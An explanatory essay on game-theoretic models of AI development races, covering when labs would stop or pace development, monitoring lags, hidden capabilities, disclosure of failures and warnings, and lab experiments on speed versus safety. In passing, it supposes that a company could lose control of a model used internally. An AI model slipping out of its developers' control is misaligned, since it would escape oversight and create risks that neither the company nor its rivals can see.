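At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the journalist Emily Chang asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in building bigger AI models if all the other big companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed at least to minimum standards. In another session, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he wished very capable AI would take the five to ten years Hassabis expected, rather than the one or two he expected himself.

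*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents Amodei as agreeing to a universal pause in this exchange with the words "I would prefer that". In the article it cites, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, he says this about a slower pace rather than a pause, and the World Economic Forum transcript attributes the words to Hassabis. According to the transcript, Amodei thought he could not slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, he said, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out.

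The writer Robert Wright, quoted in New Savanna, says Hassabis's answer is easy to give because nobody expects all the other companies to agree. But if each firm would stop once the other did, they are in a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement might hold without outside enforcement. In two papers from August and September 2026, Drew Fudenberg (co-author of the 1985 preemption model) and Andrew Koh work out when such an agreement would hold.

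### How far a race goes when each firm can see the other stop

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that develop their technology at the same constant speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard rate depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

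Once a firm's rival has stopped, a little more development raises all the firm's later profit by some percentage, but the firm also risks losing everything. It should stop when the hazard rate, the chance of that loss per unit of time, reaches the percentage rate at which development raises its profit. The discount rate doesn't affect this choice, because the firm keeps earning while it develops.

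Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to set a lower and an upper limit on the race. The lower limit is the point at which a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never advanced from the start. The upper limit is the point at which a firm would stop if it always assumed its rival would advance no further. Such a firm is too optimistic, because it expects every further advance to put it ahead. If even this firm would stop, the risk has become too high for any gain in market position to justify.

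In one of their examples, a firm's profit is its market share times a prize that grows at rate b as its technology improves. The number c measures how strongly market shares depend on who has the better technology. The hazard rate starts at h0 and grows at rate k. When the firms are level, further development raises a firm's profit at the rate b + c/2, so the ceiling is

ceiling = (1/k) × ln[(b + c/2) / h0]

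With b = 0.3, k = 0.4 and h0 = 0.2, the formulas give these results:

| Sensitivity of market shares, c | Floor | Chance of disaster by the floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.01 | 22% | 1.01 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.91 | 44% | 3.47 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 36% | 4.68 | 94% |

If market shares don't depend on relative technology, the two limits are equal. If they do, the upper limit rises steadily with c. The lower limit rises at first and then falls, because a monopolist that already has nearly the whole market has little share left to win.

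If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, backward induction implies that neither will pass the ceiling. Suppose both have reached it. If A stops, B sees this and now faces a frozen rival, so B stops too, and the race ends with the two firms level. The best A could hope for by continuing is to move ahead while B stands still, and at the ceiling even that is not worth the risk. So A stops, and B can reason the same way. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms, since each firm that stops knows the others will see it and face the same choice.

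The ceiling limits the race but doesn't make it safe. With c at 1, both firms go to the ceiling of 3.47. If they could commit to a common stopping point, they would choose 1.01 whatever the value of c, because equal progress leaves market shares unchanged. Suppose the whole market is worth 1 a year at the start and r is 0.1. Each firm then expects about 5.3 if both stop at 1.01, 5.0 if both stop immediately and 3.6 if both go to the ceiling. Perfect monitoring therefore ends the race at a point where both firms expect less than if they had stopped immediately.

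When c is above about 1.8, there is an equilibrium in which one firm stops early and the other goes further, though neither reaches the ceiling. The firm that stops early accepts a smaller market share in return for a shorter race.

Larger existing profits can also make firms stop sooner. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology reduces production costs. Raising the level of demand from 5 to 9 lowers the ceiling from 0.59 to zero, so neither firm develops. A firm with already wide profit margins gains proportionally less from cutting costs further, but it would still lose everything in a disaster.

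### When news of a stop arrives late

A company can announce that it has stopped developing, but its rivals may take months to confirm this. Fudenberg and Koh model the monitoring lag as random. During the lag, the company that has stopped loses customers to a rival that is still improving and remains exposed to the disaster that rival might cause.

To isolate the effect, they use an example in which the hazard rate is constant and so high that both firms would stop immediately under perfect monitoring. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 while it develops and shrinks at a rate of 0.25 while its rival does. The hazard rate is 1 and r is 0.1. If these are annual rates, a race would end in disaster after one year on average.

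Each firm gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profit if both stop together, and 1.18 years if both race forever. The table shows what happens if one firm stops and the other keeps racing until it finds out that its rival has stopped.

| Average monitoring lag | Payoff of the firm that stops first | Payoff of the firm that stops on hearing the news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years | 1.07 | 2.31 |
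| 2 years | 3.24 | 5.45 |
| 6 months | 6.27 | 8.08 |
| 1 month | 9.06 | 9.60 |

With a lag of 20 years, stopping first is worth less than racing forever. If each firm expects the other to race until it hears news, neither stops, and a disaster is certain. This outcome is an equilibrium whenever the average lag is longer than

(hazard rate − gain from own progress + loss from rival's progress) / (discount rate × gain from own progress)

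which here is (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 15 years. The limit falls to 7 years if the hazard rate is 0.6, and to 3 years if the hazard rate stays at 1 but r is 0.5. More dangerous technology therefore makes it easier to stop, while impatience makes it harder. Stopping together also remains an equilibrium when the lag is long, but the firms then depend on each expecting the other to do it.

With a shorter lag, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium in this example, but the firms may still stop too late. In every row of the table, the firm that stops second does better, so each waits for the other to stop first, as in a war of attrition. Faster news shortens the wait because it shrinks the advantage of stopping second, while each extra day of racing still lowers the firms' payoffs by the same amount.

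Fudenberg and Koh show that when monitoring is fast enough, the average time by which firms overshoot the ceiling is of the same order as the lag. If the firms in the example overshot by exactly one average lag, the extra chance of disaster would be 8 percent with a one-month lag and 39 percent with a six-month lag. So monitoring fast enough to prevent an endless race may still leave a large risk.

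Better monitoring is partly a technical problem. According to Fortune (2026), staff at several AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

### When a firm doubts that its rival will ever stop

So far, each firm knows that its rival would stop if it were sure that both would stop. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary, or a government that would accept any risk to win, would behave this way, so the rival need not be irrational in the everyday sense.

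Firms can then stop in two ways. They can stop together on a date that both expect, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. The chance that the rival is willing to stop has to be high enough to make one of these worthwhile. In the example with an average lag of two years, the outcomes are as follows:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Below 9% | Both race forever in every equilibrium |
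| 9% to 17% | Both may stop at once, or both may race forever |
| Above 17% | Two willing firms are unlikely to race forever |

The percentages are low because racing is so dangerous in this example that a firm gains a lot from even a small chance of ending it. With a six-month lag, a firm needs to believe the chance is above 8 percent. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the threshold would be 19 percent.

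A modest improvement in monitoring can make cooperation harder. Suppose each firm sees an 8.3 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If confirming that a rival has stopped takes longer than about 2.3 years on average, both firms can stop on an agreed date and rely on trust, because waiting for proof would mean racing for years. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes attractive, because a willing rival will soon follow.

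Even instant monitoring cannot completely replace trust. If each firm in the example thinks the chance that the other is willing to stop is below about 5 percent, both race forever, however quickly each can see what the other does. Monitoring also doesn't change what an unwilling firm does. If each firm has a 50 percent chance of being the type that never stops, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of them is that type, and in this model a disaster is then certain.

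This fits the distinction Amodei drew at Davos, where he was confident of reaching an understanding with Hassabis but not of reaching an enforceable agreement with adversaries. If he was right about both, an agreement between their companies would be easy to make but would leave them exposed to competitors that didn't join.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Most proposals ask far less of a company than stopping for good. In September 2026, for example, Amodei called for pacing, not a complete stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models the choice of how fast to develop. Each firm can pick any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time.

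Safety research advances at a steady rate that the firms cannot influence. Fudenberg and Koh call the level of capability it has made safe so far the safety threshold. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate stays the same or rises as the firm moves further past it. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, the risk continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

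The racing strategy is to develop at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms stand:

- If the firms are level and below the safety threshold, they race up to it and then advance at the same speed as safety.
- If they are level and a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are too far above it, they race.
- If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader may slow down or pause to let this happen, sometimes after racing a little further, or it may race on.

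Fudenberg and Koh find three regions. For an example, suppose that a firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 a year when it develops at full speed and shrinks at a rate of 0.25 when its rival does. Safety advances at 60 percent of full speed, r is 0.3, and the hazard rate is the same everywhere above the threshold. Starting level at the threshold, each firm would earn the following, again in years of current profit:

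| Hazard rate per year | Both race | Both pace | Which strategies are equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | 6.7 | Pacing only |

The boundaries between the regions depend on what a firm gives up by slowing to the speed of safety. If both slow down, each loses some growth from its own progress but suffers less from its rival's. If only one slows down, it loses the growth without the compensation:

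lower boundary = (1 − 0.6) × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.10

upper boundary = (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.20

When the hazard rate is below 0.10, the firms would rather race even if they could agree to pace. Above 0.20, a firm that is slightly ahead and at the safety threshold gains by slowing down even if its rival always races, because the risk stays at zero until the rival catches up. Between the two boundaries, both firms prefer pacing but each will race if it expects the other to. (If the hazard rate rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it in these comparisons with the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.)

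A firm that slows down alone may lose only a little, but even a small loss can be enough to keep the race going. In an illustration from the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh give one firm a slight lead over a rival that always races. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, it earns 0.3396, which is 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it earns if it races from the start.

Firms can also sustain pacing with a threat, where each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever after any breach. This threat is credible in the middle region because racing is already an equilibrium there. Fudenberg and Koh prove, in one version of the model, that the threat works exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. Firms cannot make such a threat in *Racing to Ruin* because a firm that has stopped cannot start again.

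Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth by matching it. If safety in the example advanced at 90 percent of full speed instead of 60 percent, the boundaries would fall to 0.025 and 0.05. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety is almost as fast as development, if the hazard rate starts at zero and rises gradually above the threshold.

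The firms also have to slow down before they get too far ahead of safety research. With a hazard rate of 0.15, two evenly matched firms in the example would pause only if safety research could catch up within about a year. If it needed longer, they would race, because they would lose too much growth during the pause while still facing the risk. A warning that safety research is many years behind could therefore lead these firms to race instead of pausing.

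Firms don't always prefer pacing. If a firm's own progress raises its profit fast enough, as it does in this example at a hazard rate of 0.15, both firms do better in another equilibrium, where they take turns developing in the risky range above the safety threshold. Because the firms count only their own profits, cooperation between them doesn't necessarily lead to the safest outcome for anyone else.

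### Hiding capabilities until deployment

In another version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a new capability becomes public, and begins to produce profit and risk, only after a fixed deployment lag. Suppose two firms have agreed to develop no faster than safety advances, and one secretly switches to full speed. Its rival finds out only after the lag, then switches to full speed too. Because both firms now develop at the same speed, the cheat keeps its lead permanently. If safety advances at 60 percent of full speed and the lag is six months, the lead is worth about ten weeks of full-speed development. A longer lag increases the lead and delays the rival's retaliation.

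Pacing is therefore possible only up to some longest lag, which depends on how dangerous it is to race. With the numbers of the last example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

| Hazard rate per year | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.11 | 8 months |
| 0.12 | 17 months |
| 0.15 | 4 years |
| 0.20 or more | Any lag |

In this analysis, a developer that hid its models for a few months would upset pacing only if the hazard rate were close to the lower boundary. But the analysis probably understates the effect of secrecy, because it assumes that a hidden model is of no use to its owner. A real developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, so a firm that cheated could build a larger lead in the same time.

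In this version, hidden models also create no danger until they are deployed. If a company could lose control of a model it was using internally, its rivals would face a risk they could not see and would have less reason to trust an agreement.

A developer can shorten the hidden period without launching sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator, such as METR, which tests what AI models can do, could work inside the company and track its internal research. This would make cheating less attractive, so it can benefit the firm that agrees to it, as long as its rival responds by pacing. In their model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, a shorter hidden period always makes pacing easier, because neither firm suspects that the other will never slow down.

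### What the results depend on

Both papers study two firms. The argument for the ceiling extends to more firms, but the results about late news and doubt may not. With several rivals, one that refuses to stop is enough to keep the race going. If a firm had four rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all four were willing would be about 41 percent.

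The results also require that a disaster hurts the firms badly and that no firm benefits from it. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about harm to society. Pacing would be harder if a firm expected to survive a disaster. In the first example with c at 1, if each firm kept half of its profit after a disaster, both would give the hazard rate only half its weight, and the ceiling would rise from 3.47 to 5.20.

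The ceiling would rise by the same amount if both firms believed the hazard rate was half as high. In the models, the firms know the hazard rate and agree on it, but real developers disagree about the danger. A cautious firm could not rely on a more optimistic rival to stop at 3.47. If one firm underestimated the risk, the effect could be much the same as if it had refused to cooperate.

Neither paper is about when to release a finished model. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so an agreement to postpone launches would not lower the risk if the companies kept doing research. By the same logic, releasing a cheaper model that doesn't advance the frontier, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in September 2026, adds no risk unless the sales pay for faster research.

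In the version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with hidden capabilities, a model becomes dangerous only when it is deployed, so holding it back reduces the immediate risk. But the delay also hides the model's capabilities from rivals for longer. Rivals may be unable to tell a company that spends an extra two months testing a model from one that is secretly racing ahead. To get the benefit of the tests without weakening an agreement, the company would have to show someone what the model can do before launch. In July 2026, Semafor reported, Hassabis proposed that developers share new models with a US standards body 30 days before release. This would shorten the hidden period by a month if the body told rivals what it had learned.

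## Allowing for progress and warnings that rivals cannot see

Most of the models so far assume each firm knows how far its rival has got. In practice, a developer may see only that its rival hasn't launched yet. The rival may be behind, improving a model it could already sell, or may have found a serious problem and quietly given up.

### What a rival's silence suggests

Suppose firm A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new type of model has a dangerous flaw, which firm B's version would share. If there is a flaw, B's tests have a 90 percent chance of finding it, and B then drops the model without telling anyone. If there is no flaw, or the tests miss it, B has a 60 percent chance of launching by the end of June.

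June ends and B has not launched. A can revise its estimate with Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how likely it made the evidence:

no flaw and no launch = 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

flaw and no launch = 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.188

chance of a flaw = 0.188 / (0.32 + 0.188) = 37%

A has two reasons to wait. B's silence has nearly doubled A's estimate of the danger. It has also made B less of a threat, because the chance that B is still in the race is now only 65 percent.

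If B always announced a failed test, silence would instead lower A's estimate of the chance of a flaw to about 2 percent, because B would stay silent despite a flaw only if its tests had missed it and B was also late. A would also know that B was still working and could launch at any time.

### Secret progress and a falling standard

In Qi's model, a firm can work out its rival's quality from the date, because quality depends only on development time. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) makes progress depend on luck. Two firms make improvements of random size at random times, and each sees only its own. The first to launch, or to patent its invention, ends the race, and the other gets less.

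In the equilibrium they find, each firm launches once the value of its work reaches a certain standard, and this standard falls over time. A firm that has heard nothing knows that its rival's work is still below the standard. Its belief about the rival is

chance that the rival is below y = F(t, y) / F(t, standard at t)

where F(t, y) is the chance that t months of work produce a value below y. The longer the rival has worked, the closer it probably is to the standard, so the fear of losing grows and each firm becomes willing to launch with less.

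For example, suppose each firm makes one improvement a month on average, and each improvement adds 1 on average to the value of a launch, with small improvements more common than large ones. Delay reduces the value by 10 percent per month, research is free and the loser gets nothing. A firm with no rival would wait until its work was worth 10, because at that point the expected gain from another month equals the loss from delay.

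Two competing firms begin with a standard almost as high, because a rival that has only just started is very unlikely to reach 10 in one step. Much later, a firm has to assume that its rival's next improvement, however small, will trigger a launch. Waiting still gains 1 a month on average, but the firm now loses 10 percent of its value to delay and risks losing all of it at a rate of once a month:

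0.1 × standard + 1 × standard = 1

standard = 0.91

The standard gets close to 0.91 only in a very long race, but Hopenhayn and Squintani's equations imply that it is already below 2 after three months.

If the firms could see each other's progress, the standard would be no higher than 0.91 from the beginning. At any higher standard, a firm would sometimes see that its rival was one improvement away from launching, and launch first. The rival would expect this and launch earlier still. With public progress, the first launch in this example would come after at most about a month on average. Hopenhayn and Squintani show more generally that firms wait longer on average when progress is secret, because neither knows when the other is close. But if the loser's payoff doesn't depend on how good the winner's invention is, they still launch earlier than they would if they shared information and maximised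 joint profit.

Leaks should therefore bring launches forward. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that growing industrial espionage, along with changes in patent law, may help explain why firms have patented faster since the mid-1980s. By the same reasoning, an AI developer whose employees talk freely about unreleased models gives its rivals a reason to launch sooner. But their game-theoretic model doesn't include safety risk, so a later launch means a more valuable product, not necessarily a safer one.

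### When a rival may have nothing to launch

Hopenhayn and Squintani's firms know from the start that they have a competitor, but a scientist with a new idea may not know whether anyone else has had it. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers who make breakthroughs in private and then decide how long to develop them before publishing. A researcher who waits produces better work but may be scooped.

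Bobtcheff and colleagues find that when researchers differ in ability, those who make discoveries faster also develop their ideas for longer. This is probably because a slow researcher who finally has a breakthrough must worry that a fast rival had it months ago, while a fast researcher has less reason to worry. The finding agrees with the corrected version of Qi's result, in which a developer that is clearly ahead can safely delay. It also means that an early launch can be a sign of weakness, since a developer that hurries out a modest model may think it is behind.

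A rival's silence can also become reassuring. In *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012), two competitors arrive at secret random times, and neither knows the other is there until the other moves. Competitive pressure doesn't simply rise or fall over time. One reason may be that early on a rival has probably not arrived, while later a rival that had arrived would probably have moved already. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, by contrast, each firm knows its rival is there, so a long silence makes the rival's launch seem closer.

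### When silence may mean failure

*Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms racing for a project that may be worthless. Each firm runs its own tests while it waits. Only a worthless project can fail a test, and it does so at some rate. A firm drops out after a failed test, and its rivals may or may not hear about it.

When failures stay private, being the first to invest is a bad sign, because rivals may have held back after seeing a failure. Economists call this a winner's curse. There is some direct evidence that firms learn from their rivals' decisions in this way. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite work by Krieger, who found that drug companies were more likely to stop a project after a rival with similar technology stopped its own, even though the rival's exit left them with less competition.

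Take two firms and a project with a 50 percent chance of being good. Investing costs 0.7, and only the first firm to invest earns anything, a revenue of 1 if the project is good. A firm therefore needs to be 70 percent confident. Suppose that a bad project fails each firm's tests at a rate of 0.8 per year. If all failures are public, each firm can count both clean records:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−1.6t)) = 0.7

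t = 0.53

If failures are private, a firm can at first learn only from its own clean record, so the exponent is 0.8 instead of 1.6 and the earliest investment comes at 1.06. After that, each firm picks its investment date at random. Its confidence rises as its own tests stay clean and falls as its rival goes on not investing. These effects cancel exactly, so its confidence stays at 70 percent.

Publishing failures therefore brings the earliest investment forward by more than six months. But whether or not failures are public, some firm eventually invests in every good project and in 43 percent of bad ones. Firms learn faster when failures are public, but competition makes them use the extra knowledge to invest sooner, and their expected profit is zero either way.

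If a bad investment also harms other people, the public may be better off when failures stay private, since the same harm then comes later. Bobtcheff and colleagues give this as a possible argument against compulsory disclosure. The argument is weak when applied to AI because it assumes identical firms and a market in which the second firm to launch earns nothing. If the firms could agree on a date, more disclosure would always help them, much as Choi and colleagues' firms gained by sharing private test results. Bobtcheff and colleagues also find that requiring both firms to disclose more can raise welfare when the second firm earns enough. They would therefore reduce the winner's advantage before promoting disclosure.

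Few firms would publish their failures voluntarily. If one firm in the example published every failure and the other published none, the secretive firm would learn from both sets of tests. Ignoring discounting, the secretive firm would expect to earn 0.086 and the open firm nothing. A reward for disclosure could change this, but one large enough to make both firms publish everything would return them to the race in which neither gains. In this model, total welfare is highest with a moderate reward that leads each firm to publish half the time on average.

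### Is it safer to know how capable a rival is?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of teams that cut safety to win, two teams usually take more risks when each can see the other's capability. But the model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide the race.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. A team's lead is its capability minus its safety level, less the same figure for its rival, and

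chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−d × lead))

where d is the "decisiveness" of the race. A team that gives up all its precautions gains 1. If d is 2, a lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning. If d is 6, it gives 65 percent.

When developers publish their capabilities, they may find that they are far apart, in which case the weaker one has little reason to gamble and the stronger one has room to be careful. Or they may find that they are nearly level, and both then cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that publishing can increase the overall risk only in a decisive race. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information when the decisiveness parameter d is above 6, and safer when d is below 6. Even above 6 the difference may be small, since Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for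 a perfectly decisive race give a risk of about 49 percent with these numbers, whether capabilities are public or private.

The teams are at least as safe when they know nobody's capability as when each knows only its own. But a developer can hardly avoid learning how good its own model is, so the practical choice is between private and public information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the results with Cold War cases. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a small Soviet lead, and the United States rushed its own satellite into orbit less than four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. In the missile race, Soviet leaders boasted about their production without proving their claims. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

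These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because there is only one case for each combination of gap size (small or large) and information (public or private). The missile race also depended on a false belief, whereas the model assumes that states judge the odds correctly.

For AI, the result suggests that comparing capabilities is safer early in a race, when nobody knows which line of research will succeed. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that physicists published major results on nuclear fission until about 1940, while a bomb still seemed distant. The same openness becomes riskier if developers come to believe that a few more months of computing will decide who wins.

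### Warnings that rivals don't believe

A developer may also have private evidence of danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, considers two AI labs that each have an early warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

A warning that makes a rival slow down benefits the lab that gives it, so the rival has reason to suspect exaggeration. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a danger is real. A lab with real evidence always warns, and a lab without it gives a false warning half the time. A rival that hears a warning should then put the chance of real danger at only 33 percent:

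0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%

If the rival could check the evidence and expose nine out of ten false warnings, a warning that passed the check would raise the figure to 83 percent. A lab that selects its most alarming results to make a point therefore weakens its own case. The conference paper finds that a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself. But such a rival is probably also close in capability, which is when Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the strongest temptation to cut safety.

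Even a warning that both labs believe may change nothing. Suppose a safety project is worthwhile above a 10 percent risk if both labs take part, but only above 50 percent for a lab that acts alone and loses its place in the race. If a warning puts the risk at 30 percent, both should act, but a lab that expects the other to keep racing will keep racing too. The conference paper calls this a hysteresis trap, meaning that the labs stay on their old course after conditions have changed, because even compelling evidence falls short of their high thresholds for action.

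### Warnings that speed up a rival

A rival may also fully believe a warning and respond by working faster. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The head of OpenAI later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from this exchange and models a warning that proves a danger is real but doesn't reveal how advanced the lab issuing it is. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival can still take the warning as a sign that it is falling behind.

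In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of dangerous findings come from advanced labs. These labs lose the most if a rival speeds up, so only 18 percent of them publish a finding, compared with 28 percent of the others. The rival allows for this, puts the chance that a warning comes from an advanced lab at 60 percent, and speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. Public warnings still lower the risk of an accident slightly, because they also help defenders fix the problem.

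A larger reward for reporting can increase the risk of accidents. When Ding raises a lab's total benefit per warning from 4 to 7, the number of warnings nearly doubles, but the rival speeds up after every one, and accidents become more likely than with no warnings. A confidential channel to defenders works much better in the example. With the benefit of a public warning back at 4, adding a channel that is almost as rewarding reduces the chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning from 61 percent to 8 percent. Labs of both kinds report more often, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much as with public warnings alone.

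The result holds only if the confidential report stays confidential and defenders can act on it. Acting on a report is easier when it describes a software flaw than when it gives evidence that a lab may be losing control of its model. The April announcement does not show that a warning made OpenAI work faster. Ding says public records cannot settle this, partly because Anthropic published capability results at the same time. There is clearer evidence that labs react to news of progress. OpenAI has reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

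### Which disclosures slow a race

News that a rival is nearly ready is the disclosure most likely to speed up a race. It removes the uncertainty that lets firms wait in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, and in a decisive race it also gives both sides a reason to cut back on safety. Proof of a wide lead should have the opposite effect, provided that the trailing developer cannot catch up by taking a gamble.

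A published failure slows any rival whose model might have the same flaw. A rule that requires firms to publish failures also reassures rivals when no failure is published. In the example at the start of this section, one such rule cut A's estimate of the danger from 37 percent to 2 percent whenever B had nothing to report. If B's tests are good, A's confidence is justified and an earlier launch may do no harm. But if A overestimates how thorough B's tests are, the rule could lead A to launch a dangerous model sooner.

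A warning is most likely to slow a race if rivals can check it without learning how far ahead the sender is. An outside evaluator could confirm the danger to other developers without sharing the model's capability scores. Rivals might still guess that the sender had made progress, so if they don't need to be more cautious, the evaluator would do better to warn only the people who can fix the problem. If the race itself is the danger, rivals have to hear the warning, and some risk of speeding them up is unavoidable.

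## Checking the models against experiments and launch records

The theories above conflict on basic questions, such as whether a third competitor brings the first launch forward and whether developers are more careful when the possible disaster is worse. Researchers can test some of these predictions by paying people to play the games, because the experimenter controls what the winner earns and what each player can see. Launch records cover real companies with much more at stake, but they rarely show why a company chose its date.

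### Racing for an investment in the laboratory

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) reports the most direct test of preemption, in which 72 students decided when to seize an investment. Each student watched the investment's value on a screen. It started at 50 points, moved up or down by 3 percent five times a second, and tended to rise. A student who invested earned the value at that moment minus a private cost of 50 to 80 points. The opportunity could also vanish at any time. It lasted 29 seconds on average in one version of the game and 67 seconds in the other.

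The students first played ten rounds alone. They then played 25 rounds in groups of three, with new groups each round, which produced 600 races. In each race, only the first student to invest earned anything. According to the theory, a student playing alone with a cost of 56 should wait until the value reaches 84 in the short version (about 50 percent above cost) and 101 in the long one (about 80 percent above). With two rivals, the student should invest by the time the value reaches 64.

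Students invested at much lower values when they had rivals. When alone, the median student invested at a value of about 80 in the short version and 87 in the long version, but in a race the median was 66 or 67. As the theory predicts, students waited longer in the long version when they were alone, but not when they had rivals. The student with the lowest cost won about 80 percent of the races, and the one with the highest cost won fewer than 5 percent. In the version published in 2010, Anderson and colleagues conclude that the experiment confirms the main qualitative predictions of their model.

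The students departed from the theory in two ways. Most invested well before the best moment when they had no competition, so competition changed their behaviour less than the theory predicted. They also became hastier with practice. They aimed for a profit of 7 or 8 points in the first race, but by the 25th the trend had fallen to about 4.4 in the short version and 2.7 in the long one. If developers learn in the same way, a long series of launches could become more rushed than an equilibrium calculation implies.

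The experiment fixes the first-mover share at 1, so it shows that people rush when second place is worth nothing, but not what they would do if the follower kept 30 or 45 percent of the market. The students also learned whether a rival had invested only after the round ended, which ruled out the quick responses that make late joint launches possible in Fudenberg and Tirole's model.

People also seem to play waiting games roughly as predicted. In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) ran 3,800 contests in which firms in an overcrowded market had to decide when to leave. The less efficient firms tended to leave first, and at close to the predicted time. These players were choosing when to quit rather than when to launch, but they also had to decide whether to accept further losses by waiting a little longer in case the other side gave way.

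### People choosing between speed and safety

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned Han's earlier model of safe and unsafe developers into a game for human players. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 finished.

Two players each chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Unsafe earned more points within a round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

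However, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. Under these rules, players who never change their choice have the following expected payoffs in a nine-round race. The last column shows what the participants did after the first round.

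| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, a player who has to keep to one choice does better with Unsafe whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the game becomes a coordination game, in which each player does better by matching the other. Safe is then the better choice if the player puts the chance of an Unsafe rival below 32 percent when the maximum risk is 60 percent, or below 97 percent when it is 90 percent. Participants should therefore have been much more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they behaved the same. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered this comparison and a prediction that people's attitude to risk in a separate gambling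 task would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

One possible reason is that players could choose Safe in some rounds and Unsafe in others. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe step in a nine-round race wins the whole prize, and the chance of a setback is only 10 percent even in the riskiest version. This raises the expected payoff from 59 to 99. A small shortcut can be worthwhile even when constant risk-taking would be ruinous, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of teams that cut safety to win. But this doesn't explain why participants took risks in more than half of the rounds.

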